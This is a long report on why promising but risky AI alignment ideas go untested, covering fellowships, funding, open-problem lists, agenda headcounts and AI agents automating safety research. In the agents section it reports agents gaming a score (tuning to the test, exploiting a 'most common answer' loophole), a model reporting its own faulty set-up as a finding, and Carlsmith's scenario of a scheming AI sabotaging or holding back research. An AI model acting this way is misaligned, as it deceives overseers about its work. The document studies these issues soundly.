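| Start | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| After 5 years | 270 | 20 | 6.9% |
| After 10 years | 810 | 40 | 4.7% |

In this example, the number of mentors for unusual ideas quadruples, but their share of the field falls by more than half. A newcomer with an unusual idea would have more people to ask but would also compete with many more newcomers for the field's jobs and money. The example assumes that everyone stays with the agenda they trained in, but people do switch, and a single good result can draw dozens of researchers to a neglected subject.

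Yams and colleagues concluded that training more agenda-setters takes a lot of time from experts who have little to spare, and produces few results along the way. Ordinary mentoring also takes time. In the winter 2023–24 programme, 95% of mentors said that taking another fellow would slow their own projects. This trade-off is difficult for someone who is one of very few people pursuing an agenda, because they could spend the same hours making the agenda work or finding someone to continue it.

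MATS does consider "exploration value" when it selects mentors, including whether an agenda could change how the whole field thinks. Mentor selection is probably the easiest place to correct the imbalance, since one added mentor can open places for several fellows, but this works only if suitable mentors are available.

The evidence on who stays in the field reveals little about unusual ideas. In an earlier survey by MATS, 49% of alumni who responded were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% were doing independent alignment research. Some of the independent researchers had presumably chosen to work that way, but others may not have found an employer who wanted their idea.

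### Ways to take a risk early

| Route | Time for the risky idea | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short test beside a safe project | About 2 weeks of a 10-week fellowship | A somewhat weaker main project |
| Longer fellowship | 6 to 12 months | A later start in a permanent job |
| Doctorate | Several years | Low pay, and a question that may go out of date |
| Job on an existing agenda first | Little or none at the start | Years on other people's questions |

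A fellow can try a risky idea with the least drop in her chance of a good result by running a short test of it alongside a safe project. Suppose she has an 80% chance of a presentable result if she spends ten weeks on the safe project, and a 70% chance if she spends eight. She spends the other two weeks on a pilot of the risky idea, which passes 24% of the time, as in the earlier example. If the outcomes are independent, she has a 77% chance of at least one good result (1 − 0.30 × 0.76). That is three percentage points lower than if she had spent all ten weeks on the safe project, but she now has a roughly one-in-four chance of leaving with evidence for a larger grant.

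She should run the pilot first, because a safe project tends to expand to fill the programme. Her computing budget may limit what she can try. MATS's $8,000 a month comes to about $18,000 over ten weeks, and the $10,000 comparison of satisficing and maximising described earlier would use more than half of that. She can also ask her mentor at the start for a reference that comments separately on her choice of question, her independence and the quality of her experiments. Employers told MATS they would value structured references like this, which would also make it easier for a mentor to praise a good test of an idea that failed.

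A fellowship extension gives fellows another chance to try the risky idea. MATS's *Summer 2026* offers a funded extension of 6 to 12 months to fellows who show strong potential in the main programme, and in recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied got one. MATS found that 75% of the 36 fellows in a four-month extension in 2024 had published a paper, a forum post or code. Fellows still have to show their potential in the first ten weeks, so it makes sense to do the safe project then and leave most of the risk for the extension.

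A doctorate allows much more time. In the 2024 interviews, academics also valued Connectors more than companies and small nonprofits did, though they wanted new work to connect with older research on AI. But doctoral students spend several years on a low stipend, and someone who starts in 2027 may finish after AI has changed both the question and the job market. That possible change is a stronger objection to a thesis about one current model than to a thesis about a problem that will probably outlast that model.

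A doctoral student should also try to work with someone in AI safety before graduating. In one MATS cohort, mentors gave fellows with a reference from an AI safety organisation an average rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others. Fellows with a reference from an academic machine-learning researcher averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for those without one. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers only 86 people, and AI safety references did not help predict mentors' ratings once the analysis accounted for reviewers' scores. These references therefore probably matter more for getting selected than for predicting good work.

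The remaining route is to take a job on an existing agenda and try the risky idea later. This offers a salary, colleagues and practice, and it matches what employers want now. At a frontier AI company, research posts involve testing new ideas, while implementation posts involve making a product safer without making it worse at anything else. Companies fill implementation posts mostly with their own engineers. Even in a research post, someone may spend years on other people's questions before getting a chance to pursue their own. Most organisations in the 2024 interviews weren't interested in Connectors but would have made an exception for an experienced researcher with a record of influential ideas, though a record of carrying out somebody else's ideas well might not have been enough.

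## Finding out which ideas remain untested, and why

Before spending two weeks of a fellowship or a first grant on a risky idea, a researcher needs to know whether someone has already tried it. Even if a search finds no published result, someone may still have tried it, because many researchers never write up their failures.

Suppose researchers have already tested half of all ideas like this one, and 5% of tested ideas work. They publish every success but only 30% of failures. If a literature search finds no test of the idea, the chance that it is untested is about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, someone has tried it and failed without publishing the result, so the idea's chance of working drops from 5% to about 3%. Suppose also that asking a few well-chosen people would uncover 80% of the unpublished failures. If none of them knows of a failed attempt, the chance that the idea is untested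 rises to about 88%, and its chance of working rises to 4.4%.

### How to search

1. **Write the idea down as a test.** Say what the experiment would change, what it would measure and what result would count against the idea. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether an earlier paper tested the same thing.
2. **Collect its other names.** Satisficing, for example, appears in Arb Research's review as "mild optimisation", and some older work on a closely related idea uses the word "quantilisation".
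3. **Search the lists of open problems, then the papers and forum posts.** Look at later work that cites the closest paper, since a follow-up may have tested the idea in passing.
4. **Search for failures separately.** Final reports to funders, fellowship projects and posts explaining a change of direction are good places to look. Arb Research also records lines of work that didn't pan out.
5. **Ask the people closest to the idea.** Good candidates are an author of the nearest paper, someone who has left that team, and a grantmaker who reads proposals on the subject. "Did you try this, and how far did you get?" will get a more useful answer than "Is this idea new?"

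A search for tests comparing satisficing and maximising models would start with the four papers that Arb Research found on mild optimisation in the year to November 2025. People are evidently working on the agenda, but this comparison might still be untested. The researchers who wrote the papers are the most likely to know.

### Lists of open problems

The best record of what happens to a public list of open problems comes from interpretability. In December 2022 Neel Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, and a companion spreadsheet let people record work they had started or finished. By July 2023 only 12 of the 200 problems had any work listed, according to *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), a play-money prediction market. Its traders expected the share to reach about 23% by 2025.

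The first 98 entries in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* include notes dated as late as May 2025. About 20 of these entries link to work on the problem, though a few of the links lead only to partial or preliminary results. The easiest problems were much more likely than the rest to have linked work.

| Difficulty grade | Problems | With linked work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
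| A (easiest) | 13 | 9 | 69% |
| B, or a range of grades | 64 | 9 | 14% |
| C or D (hardest) | 21 | 2 | 10% |

This fits Wentworth's complaint that researchers drift toward easy problems, but Nanda wrote the list partly for beginners, who had good reason to start with the problems graded A. None of the 23 problems about very small language models had linked work, even though most were only moderately difficult.

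An empty entry doesn't prove that nobody has worked on a problem. The spreadsheet has nothing beside the problem of reverse engineering Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello, although Nanda himself published work in 2023 on how that model represents the board. Another eight entries name a volunteer but no result. Those people may have lost interest, run out of time or found that the idea didn't work, but the spreadsheet has no column for the reason.

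Lists also go out of date. In July 2024 Nanda stopped recommending his own, partly because it didn't mention sparse autoencoders, and eight months later his team made those a lower priority. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) is a newer survey that combines the views of many researchers. Apollo Research compiled it for Schmidt Sciences, so it also shows what one funder wanted to know before spending money on the subject.

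Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo maintains *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, where "evals" means tests of what AI models can do or tend to do. Many entries give a difficulty and a time estimate, from two days to six months, and anyone can start without asking permission. Some include a note that another group has since built a good version, but nobody keeps a tally. One entry describes experiments that Hobbhahn and his colleagues still think are worth doing but decided not to run because other things were more important. Another project is a realistic demonstration of a model scheming. According to the entry, a post reporting three months of failed attempts would also be useful, as evidence that current alignment methods work fairly well.

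Anthropic's alignment researchers published their recommended directions in January 2025, including evaluation, interpretability, oversight and robustness. The directions are broad, so there is no obvious way to count how many of them people took up. Lists of open problems also exist for AI control. AE Studio, a software company, looks for overlooked alignment ideas under the name "neglected approaches", lends engineers to theorists who need them, and builds prototypes. It prefers methods that would make a model more capable as well as safer, since companies would adopt those willingly. That preference probably excludes some good ideas whose only benefit is safety.

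### How many people work on each agenda

Arb Research's 2025 review estimates how many full-time workers each agenda has and names some of the funders. The table shows a selection.

| Agenda | Papers in a year | Full-time equivalents | Funders named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering models | 33 | 100–200 | None |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | 44 | 50–100 | AI companies, Coefficient Giving and others |
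| Learning dynamics, including singular learning theory | 14 | 10–50 | Manifund, Survival and Flourishing Fund, EA Funds |
| Mild optimisation, including satisficing | 4 | 10–50 | Google DeepMind |
| Neglected approaches | 3 | 15 | AE Studio |
| Heuristic explanations of neural networks | 5 | 1–10 | None |
| Learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of aligned agents | 6 | 3 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, UK AISI and others |

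These are rough guesses. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so a range such as 1–10 could be several times too high or too low without anyone noticing. Money is even harder to trace. The review usually names funders without amounts, and the few sums it gives are hard to compare. For example, it lists more than $1 million from Coefficient Giving for research on how training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can make it misbehave more generally, and $289,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to one organisation studying models' values.

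The reviewers warn that they mostly capture legible work, which matters most for anyone using the table to find neglected ideas. They read papers and blog posts but not private documents or chat servers, where early theoretical work often stays for months. The gap in size between reverse engineering and the smallest agendas is therefore probably narrower than the table suggests. A small agenda may also be the right size. Whether three people are too few or too many depends on how promising the theory is, which a headcount doesn't measure.

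### Does almost nobody work on aligning superintelligence?

In June 2026 a dispute broke out over how many people were working directly on how to align superintelligent AI. After meeting someone who assumed that a large share of the AI safety community was, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) replied in *PSA* that almost nobody was. They could name the Alignment Research Center, probably Resolution (then called Sequent, announced the day before), parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered academics and independent researchers. They classed most other work, including evaluations, control and policy, as indirect. They didn't say this division of effort was a mistake, and neither works on alignment. They later softened the title, calling the original unnecessarily provocative.

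A commenter on *PSA* estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting research on supervising capable models, how training generalises, interpretability and provoking models into bad behaviour. That is close to the roughly 300 alignment researchers that *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* counted in 2023, although the two estimates may define alignment work differently.

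Both sides knew about most of the same people but disagreed about whether those people's work counts. Those who favour the narrow count argue that methods for today's models often work only because the models are weak, so researchers who aim at current systems will keep choosing approaches that later fail. The long reply's author considers this an unproven assumption, and thinks that deliberately creating misaligned models to study may be the best alignment work available and that better measurement and scientific understanding could be most of what the field needs. Another participant pointed out that Nguyen and Barnett were inconsistent in counting one speculative kind of interpretability but leaving out people extending the established kind.

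Work on aligning "superintelligent" AI can also have either of two goals. One is a method that works however capable AI becomes. The other is a method that aligns the earliest superintelligent systems, which might then help align their successors. Far fewer people work on the first goal, but the second may be easier and might be enough.

Some participants doubted that theory could get far ahead of experiment. Canning came about 50 years before germ theory explained it, and steam engines about 100 years before thermodynamics. Others cited general relativity, which Einstein developed mostly from theory. One participant replied that trial and error is a poor plan when a single error could be fatal. If that is right, theoretical bets can still be worthwhile despite their weak historical record, though that record suggests most of them will fail.

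The narrow count can help correct outsiders' impressions. It is weak evidence of a backlog of untested ideas, because a field can have few people working on a problem and also few good ideas to test.

### Three risky bets and what became of them

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano in 2021, wants to explain neural networks well enough to predict their rare failures. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe on one input in a million. Testers who try 100,000 random inputs have less than a 10% chance of seeing the failure. They would need about 3 million inputs for a 95% chance. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes to estimate the failure rate from the model's internal structure instead. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate.

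Open Philanthropy gave ARC two general support grants, one of $265,000 and one of $1.25 million in November 2022. ARC also housed the evaluation team that later became METR, so only part of this money went to theory.

ARC first tried its approach on language models, where methods that used the models' internals beat simple random sampling, as the talk *Low probability estimation* describes. The team then moved to a much simpler case, basic neural networks with random weights, to work out the theory. In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that estimates the average output of wide networks of this kind more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. The method tracks how the statistics of the input change from layer to layer.

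An example shows how ARC's estimates differ from sampling. Imagine 1,000 hidden values, each +1 or −1, with no known reason to expect more of either. Someone checks ten and finds seven +1s and three −1s. Sampling assumes that the other values are similar and estimates the average at 0.4. An estimate like ARC's counts each unchecked value as zero, its expected average, which gives 0.004. This caution matters if a model might behave well on every input its testers try but badly on others. But trained networks are full of patterns, and the estimate will be poor if the other 990 values follow one that nobody has found.

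Finding those patterns is the least developed part of the research. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of ARC's researchers, calls many of its ideas about this half-baked and says the team doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example. The team has also spent little time on real-world data. A related plan to detect when a model gets good results for the wrong reasons is mostly on hold because nobody has turned it into a precise mathematical conjecture.

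Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he puts the chance of reaching its most ambitious goals at about 10%. He is confident that good explanations of neural networks exist, but thinks the chance that finding them is practical is below 50%. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of knowing within 6 to 12 months. He estimates that the next few years of work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. That would be a large effect for one small organisation, though he was recruiting when he wrote this.

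He also gives one of the main arguments against joining. He thinks there is a 70–80% chance that existing methods could in principle keep working up to broadly superhuman AI, in which case the bigger danger is that companies apply them badly. In *ARC's research agenda*, an outside mathematician finds the mathematics solid but objects that the case for its safety benefits is unclear. The mathematician discloses having reached the second round of a MATS selection for work with ARC before being rejected.

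Many settings of a neural network's parameters can produce the same behaviour, and singular learning theory uses mathematics to relate the shape of that set of settings to what the network learns. Timaeus, a nonprofit that started in 2023, hopes to use the theory to notice when a model acquires a new internal structure during training, before the structure causes trouble. Arb Research names Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds as funders of this line of work, which suggests that it relied on small, flexible funders at first.

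Researchers at Timaeus and their collaborators began with small models, tracking a measure of each model's effective complexity during training. They found that the measure divided training into distinct stages, which matched changes in the model's behaviour and internal workings. This supports the scientific part of the idea, but it is still unknown whether anyone can use such measurements to catch a dangerous change in a very large model. With Daniel Murfet now at Resolution, the idea has a much richer backer than the ones it started with. It gained that support through several years of small results, without a decisive test.

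In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began new research directions aimed at different foundations for AI that would make advanced systems easier to understand and align. Individual donors paid for much of its work, and Open Philanthropy gave it general support of $3.75 million over three years in 2017 and about $7.7 million over two years in 2020. In late 2020 MIRI announced that the new directions had largely failed, because its leaders no longer had enough hope in them to keep them as the main focus. It later shifted its emphasis to policy and public communication.

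MIRI had kept most of this research private, partly because it feared that its findings could speed up AI development. Outsiders know that the programme failed, but not which approaches the staff tried or where each one failed. A researcher with a similar idea today would have to ask former staff whether it had been tried. Secrecy may have been right if the results were dangerous, but it removed most of the value that a documented failure would have had for others.

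### Why an idea stays in the backlog

An idea may have no published test because it is weak, because nobody has found the person it needs, because nobody has provided the money or access it needs, or because someone tested it and kept the failure private. We would expect to see different evidence in each case.

| Explanation | Evidence to look for | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The idea is weak | Specialists independently give the same reasons for doubting it, and paid tests teach little | Leave it alone |
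| No suitable person | Money and compute go unused until someone with the right skills arrives | Recruit, mentor or find a collaborator |
| No money or access | Capable people are ready and start soon after a grant or model becomes available | Fund it or arrange access |
| An unpublished failure | Private enquiries turn up earlier attempts | Pay someone to write them up |

Many ideas on old lists probably remain untested because they are weak or outdated. Nanda withdrew his recommendation after less than two years, and many of the remaining problems concern models so small that few people now care about the answers. Good ideas can also go untested because researchers choose better ones, as with the evaluation experiments that Hobbhahn's group set aside. A newcomer with more time to spare could sensibly run those experiments.

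Of the reasons ideas remain untested, a shortage of suitable people has the clearest examples. According to the overview of ARC's research, the most neglected part of the programme is deciding what to align an AI to, because few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider alignment problem. The work on random networks is easier to share. Outside academics can each extend it to a type of model they know well, and ARC has opened part of it to the public through a contest. Both parts draw on the same organisation's money, but they differ in how many people have the skills to do them. AI agents that run experiments may help more with work that can be handed out than with work that needs a rare combination of skills.

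Most reports of talent shortages come from employers and funders, who may describe high standards or unattractive jobs as a lack of talent. A better test would be to offer a well-paid post working on one neglected idea, then record who applied and why any applicants were turned down.

At the largest funder, a lack of money is less often the reason ideas go untested than it was a few years ago. Michael Dickens left technical research out of his 2025 review of the AI safety field for Rethink Priorities, partly because many grantmakers were already looking for neglected ideas there. Smaller funders still turn away proposals they like, as Harms did in the corrigibility round, but those proposals weren't all high-risk ideas. Access is a separate problem, as a participant in the June dispute noted. Without access, an idea about how training shapes a frontier model can remain untested even if a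 funder offers $1 million to test it.

Nobody has measured the number of unpublished failures. The eight volunteers on Nanda's spreadsheet could account for several, MIRI's programme almost certainly produced many, and companies probably have more. One commenter on *PSA* said that people who work on making deployed models honest learn a lot about supervising AI, and regretted that they don't publish what they learn. A confidential survey could produce a first estimate cheaply by asking a few hundred researchers to list the last five ideas they tested, whether each worked, and whether anyone outside the team could find the result. Asking about specific recent tests would make researchers less likely to remember only their successes.

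To separate the other three explanations, a funder could take 120 ideas that still looked untested after a search and private enquiries, and randomly assign them to four groups of 30. One group would get only a public listing. Another would also get up to $10,000 and the necessary compute, a third would get help finding a mentor or collaborator, and the last would get both. The grants would cost at most $600,000.

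After a year, the funder would count how many ideas in each group had reached a proper test. If three ideas in the listing group and twelve in the money group had been tested, lack of money was an obstacle. If more ideas were tested only in the groups with a mentor or collaborator, the obstacle was a shortage of people. With 30 ideas per group, the experiment could detect only large differences, such as three versus twelve.

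The ideas were probably weak if few people took them up even when offered money and help, or if the completed tests taught specialists little. Successes would be too rare to show whether the ideas were weak, but specialists who didn't know which group an idea came from could rate how much each result, including each failure, changed their minds.

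## Using AI agents to test more ideas

Some ideas go untested because nobody has time to run the experiment. *AI agents* could help test more of them. These systems carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing code, starting a training run and reading the results, with little supervision. How much time they save on a risky idea depends on what its test involves and how long a person needs to judge the outcome.

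### Which parts of a test agents can do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents finished 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the rise may come from researchers handing over different tasks.

Success varies widely with the kind of work. The table below adds figures for broad categories from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a figure for environments from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the same report. These categories match the stages of a test only roughly.

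| Stage of a test | OpenAI's nearest category | Finished by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Research infrastructure | 43% |
| Code | Training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Runs | Launching training runs | 35% |
| Runs | Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Analysis | Analytical assignments | 58% |
| Write-up | Communication | 69% |

Agents are better at watching an experiment than at building one. Testing a new idea often requires building a new environment, which is a set of tasks for a model and the code that scores it. If a test needed five of the shorter tasks and agents had an independent 46% chance of completing each, they would finish the test without help only 2% of the time (0.46^5). Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents spent four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

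People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers where the key ideas behind its two latest models came from. Those working on safety monitoring and on the later stages of training credited every idea they named to people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long. If people do fall behind soon, the human judgement that the MATS employers are betting on may lose its value.

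Heavy use of agents is expensive. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day, at the prices outside customers pay. An average BlueDot Rapid Grant would cover little more than a day at that rate, though a newcomer testing one idea may need far fewer agents.

### Two experiments at Anthropic

In two experiments published in 2026, Anthropic's researchers let agents propose methods as well as test them.

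The first concerned a weak model that supervises a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had a small model label pairs of chat replies by which one people would prefer, with many mistakes. The agents had to train a larger model from those labels. Their score was:

> Gap recovered = (trained model's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

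If the weak teacher scores 60% and the larger model would score 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine Claude agents then recovered 0.97 in five days. Their 800 hours of combined work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The 0.97 probably overstates how well the method works, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and tune their work to the test. On other data, which gives better evidence, the same method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, according to Import AI (2026). But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied the method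 too crudely.

The agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail, which is the most interesting result for high-risk ideas. One method, which the researchers found alien, recovered 75% of the gap by keeping only the training examples whose labels fit the larger model's internal representation of the data.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to look for training methods that reduce ten known faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents proposed methods and tested them on a small open model in runs of about 30 minutes. Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, combined across several benchmarks. An automatic check disqualified methods that damaged the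 model's general abilities. The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for exploiting flaws in a measure of success. For all ten faults, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults the researchers had addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing a result, and because the agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores and so probably overstates how well the method works. The difference in price is harder to dismiss, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost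 $960, plus the cost of the processors.

### Research without a score

In both experiments, the agents received a numerical score after every attempt. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, instead gave leading models some of its own work and graded them as it would grade its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch counts that as failure because a person still has to find and fix each mistake. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

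A second round in November had much the same outcome. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

Reusing old ideas matters less if a person supplies the idea, but the other two weaknesses could ruin the test. In one of Epoch's pilot experiments, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An error like this is easy to miss when the idea is a long shot, because people already expect it to fail. The result of a faulty set-up could then go on record as evidence against a good idea.

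### From a shortage of money to a shortage of judgement

A hypothetical funder has $500,000 a year for tests and one specialist who can spend 100 days judging the results. Each result takes the specialist two days to check the set-up, decide whether the outcome means what the agent reports, and recommend whether to continue. Agents then cut the price of a test from $50,000 to $5,000.

| | At $50,000 a test | At $5,000 a test |
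|---|---|---|
| Tests the money allows | 10 | 100 |
| Tests the specialist can judge | 50 | 50 |
| Tests run and judged | 10 | 50 |
| Expected successes, at 5% each | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Money left over | $0 | $250,000 |

The price falls by a factor of ten, but the number of useful tests rises only fivefold. Another price cut would not increase that number, but halving the time needed to judge a result would double it.

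The funder could spend the leftover money on a second specialist. At $150 an hour, a review lasting two eight-hour days costs $2,400, and the budget would then cover 83 tests. But funders and employers already struggle to hire such people, so a second specialist may not be available. Alternatively, one specialist could spend half a day on each of 100 results, which would leave 50 days for full reviews of the best 25. However, this favours results that someone can understand in half a day, so it brings back the bias toward legible work.

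This limit mostly doesn't apply to problems where there is a good way to score results. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They used most of their judgement earlier, when they designed the test and tried to close its loopholes, but they missed several. In the mathematics data, for example, the agents discovered that the most common answer to a question was often the right one, which let them score well without solving the intended problem. Wen and colleagues now expect designing evaluations to be the main bottleneck in alignment research.

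### New ideas or more of the familiar ones

Agents mostly try familiar ideas when left to themselves. When Wen and colleagues gave nine agents no starting direction, they soon settled on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own answers. Giving each agent a different, loosely worded direction kept their approaches varied and improved their scores. In the later experiment, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used one technique from an earlier paper, and 95% of those for power seeking used another standard technique.

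The human researchers' ideas may have been no more original than the agents'. An AI judge scored the novelty of the agents' winning methods at 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, and the human ideas at 36 and 41. When Chen and colleagues repeated both searches and accepted only methods that the judge considered novel enough, the winners' scores rose to 64 and 66, with no loss on the benchmarks. In a separate audit of the models' behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Two searches and one AI judge are limited evidence, but they suggest that agents can explore a wider range of ideas if instructed to.

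A funder who wants to clear a backlog would need to give agents different instructions from the ones in this experiment. Chen and colleagues started 30 searches from a researcher's idea, but let the agents abandon it after a fair try if something else worked better. That makes sense when the aim is a high score. To find out whether a particular idea works, an agent should stay with it until the answer is clear, and write up the failure if it doesn't work. Wen and colleagues point out that agents already log every dead end, so unpublished failures could become rarer if employers release the logs.

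Wen and colleagues also hope that handing over well-specified problems will free people for "vaguer, riskier bets". It might, but making experiments easier to run doesn't change how funders and employers treat failure. A researcher who needs visible results could use the extra time to run ten more experiments that are likely to succeed. Fortune reports that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but the count doesn't show whether the experiments had become more varied.

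### Tests that stay expensive

Agents should make tests like the comparison of satisficing and maximising models much cheaper, because these tests use small open models and have a clear score.

Agents barely reduce the cost of a test that requires training a frontier model. If the training run costs $5 million and the staff work costs $50,000, removing 90% of the staff work saves less than 1% of the total. The researcher also needs access to the model. Chen and colleagues had that access when they asked an agent to prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. An outsider with the same agent and idea could not have run the test. Small models are only a partial substitute, because a method that works on them can fail on large ones,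 and some methods need a capable model to work.

How much agents can help with a theoretical idea depends largely on whether anyone has stated it precisely. Once a theorist has a mathematical conjecture, agents can look for a proof and other people can check it. One of ARC's plans stalled before it reached a conjecture. Somebody still has to decide what to prove, and no benchmark can test whether an agent has chosen the right definition.

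### Carlsmith's case for automating alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that people should try extremely hard to automate AI safety research. Learning to build superintelligent AI safely could take a huge amount of difficult work. There may not be enough time for that work if AI speeds up the development of more capable systems while safety research still depends on too few people, working slowly.

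His intermediate goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence without help, they could also build the MVP first and use it to speed up the remaining work. An alignment MVP might be achievable even if people can't build an aligned superintelligence directly.

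Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance, but he describes several ways it could fail:

- **Scheming.** The AI is capable enough but seeks power for itself, and sabotages its research or holds back its best work.
- **Evaluation.** The AI isn't scheming, but people can't tell its good research from work that only looks good.
- **Scarce data and effort.** Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to learn from, or nobody does the tedious work of fitting the AI to the task.
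- **Too little time or money.** The alignment MVP exists, but developers don't give it enough time, computing power or staff to finish the job.
- **Limits of the approach.** Research at the level of top human experts isn't enough to solve the problem, however much of it AI produces.

He examines evaluation most closely. Some research aims to improve a number, as both Anthropic experiments did. Other research resembles ordinary empirical science, where people have to interpret experiments but can correct their interpretations with further experiments. Conceptual research has no number to improve and no experiments to correct mistakes, so people can only think and argue about it, and in fields like philosophy they go on disagreeing for a very long time. Many theoretical long shots are conceptual.

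Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical work. He hopes this automated work will produce better ways to judge conceptual work, for instance by testing how well AI systems can help people assess arguments. He also suspects that reaching an alignment MVP won't take major conceptual advances. If he is wrong, the plan risks becoming circular, because people would need AI's help with conceptual research before they had an AI they could trust to do it.

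He also considers the shortages of data, effort, time and money extremely serious, and admits he has no sophisticated answer to them. People would have to do the work, and developers would have to hold back more capable systems until it is finished.
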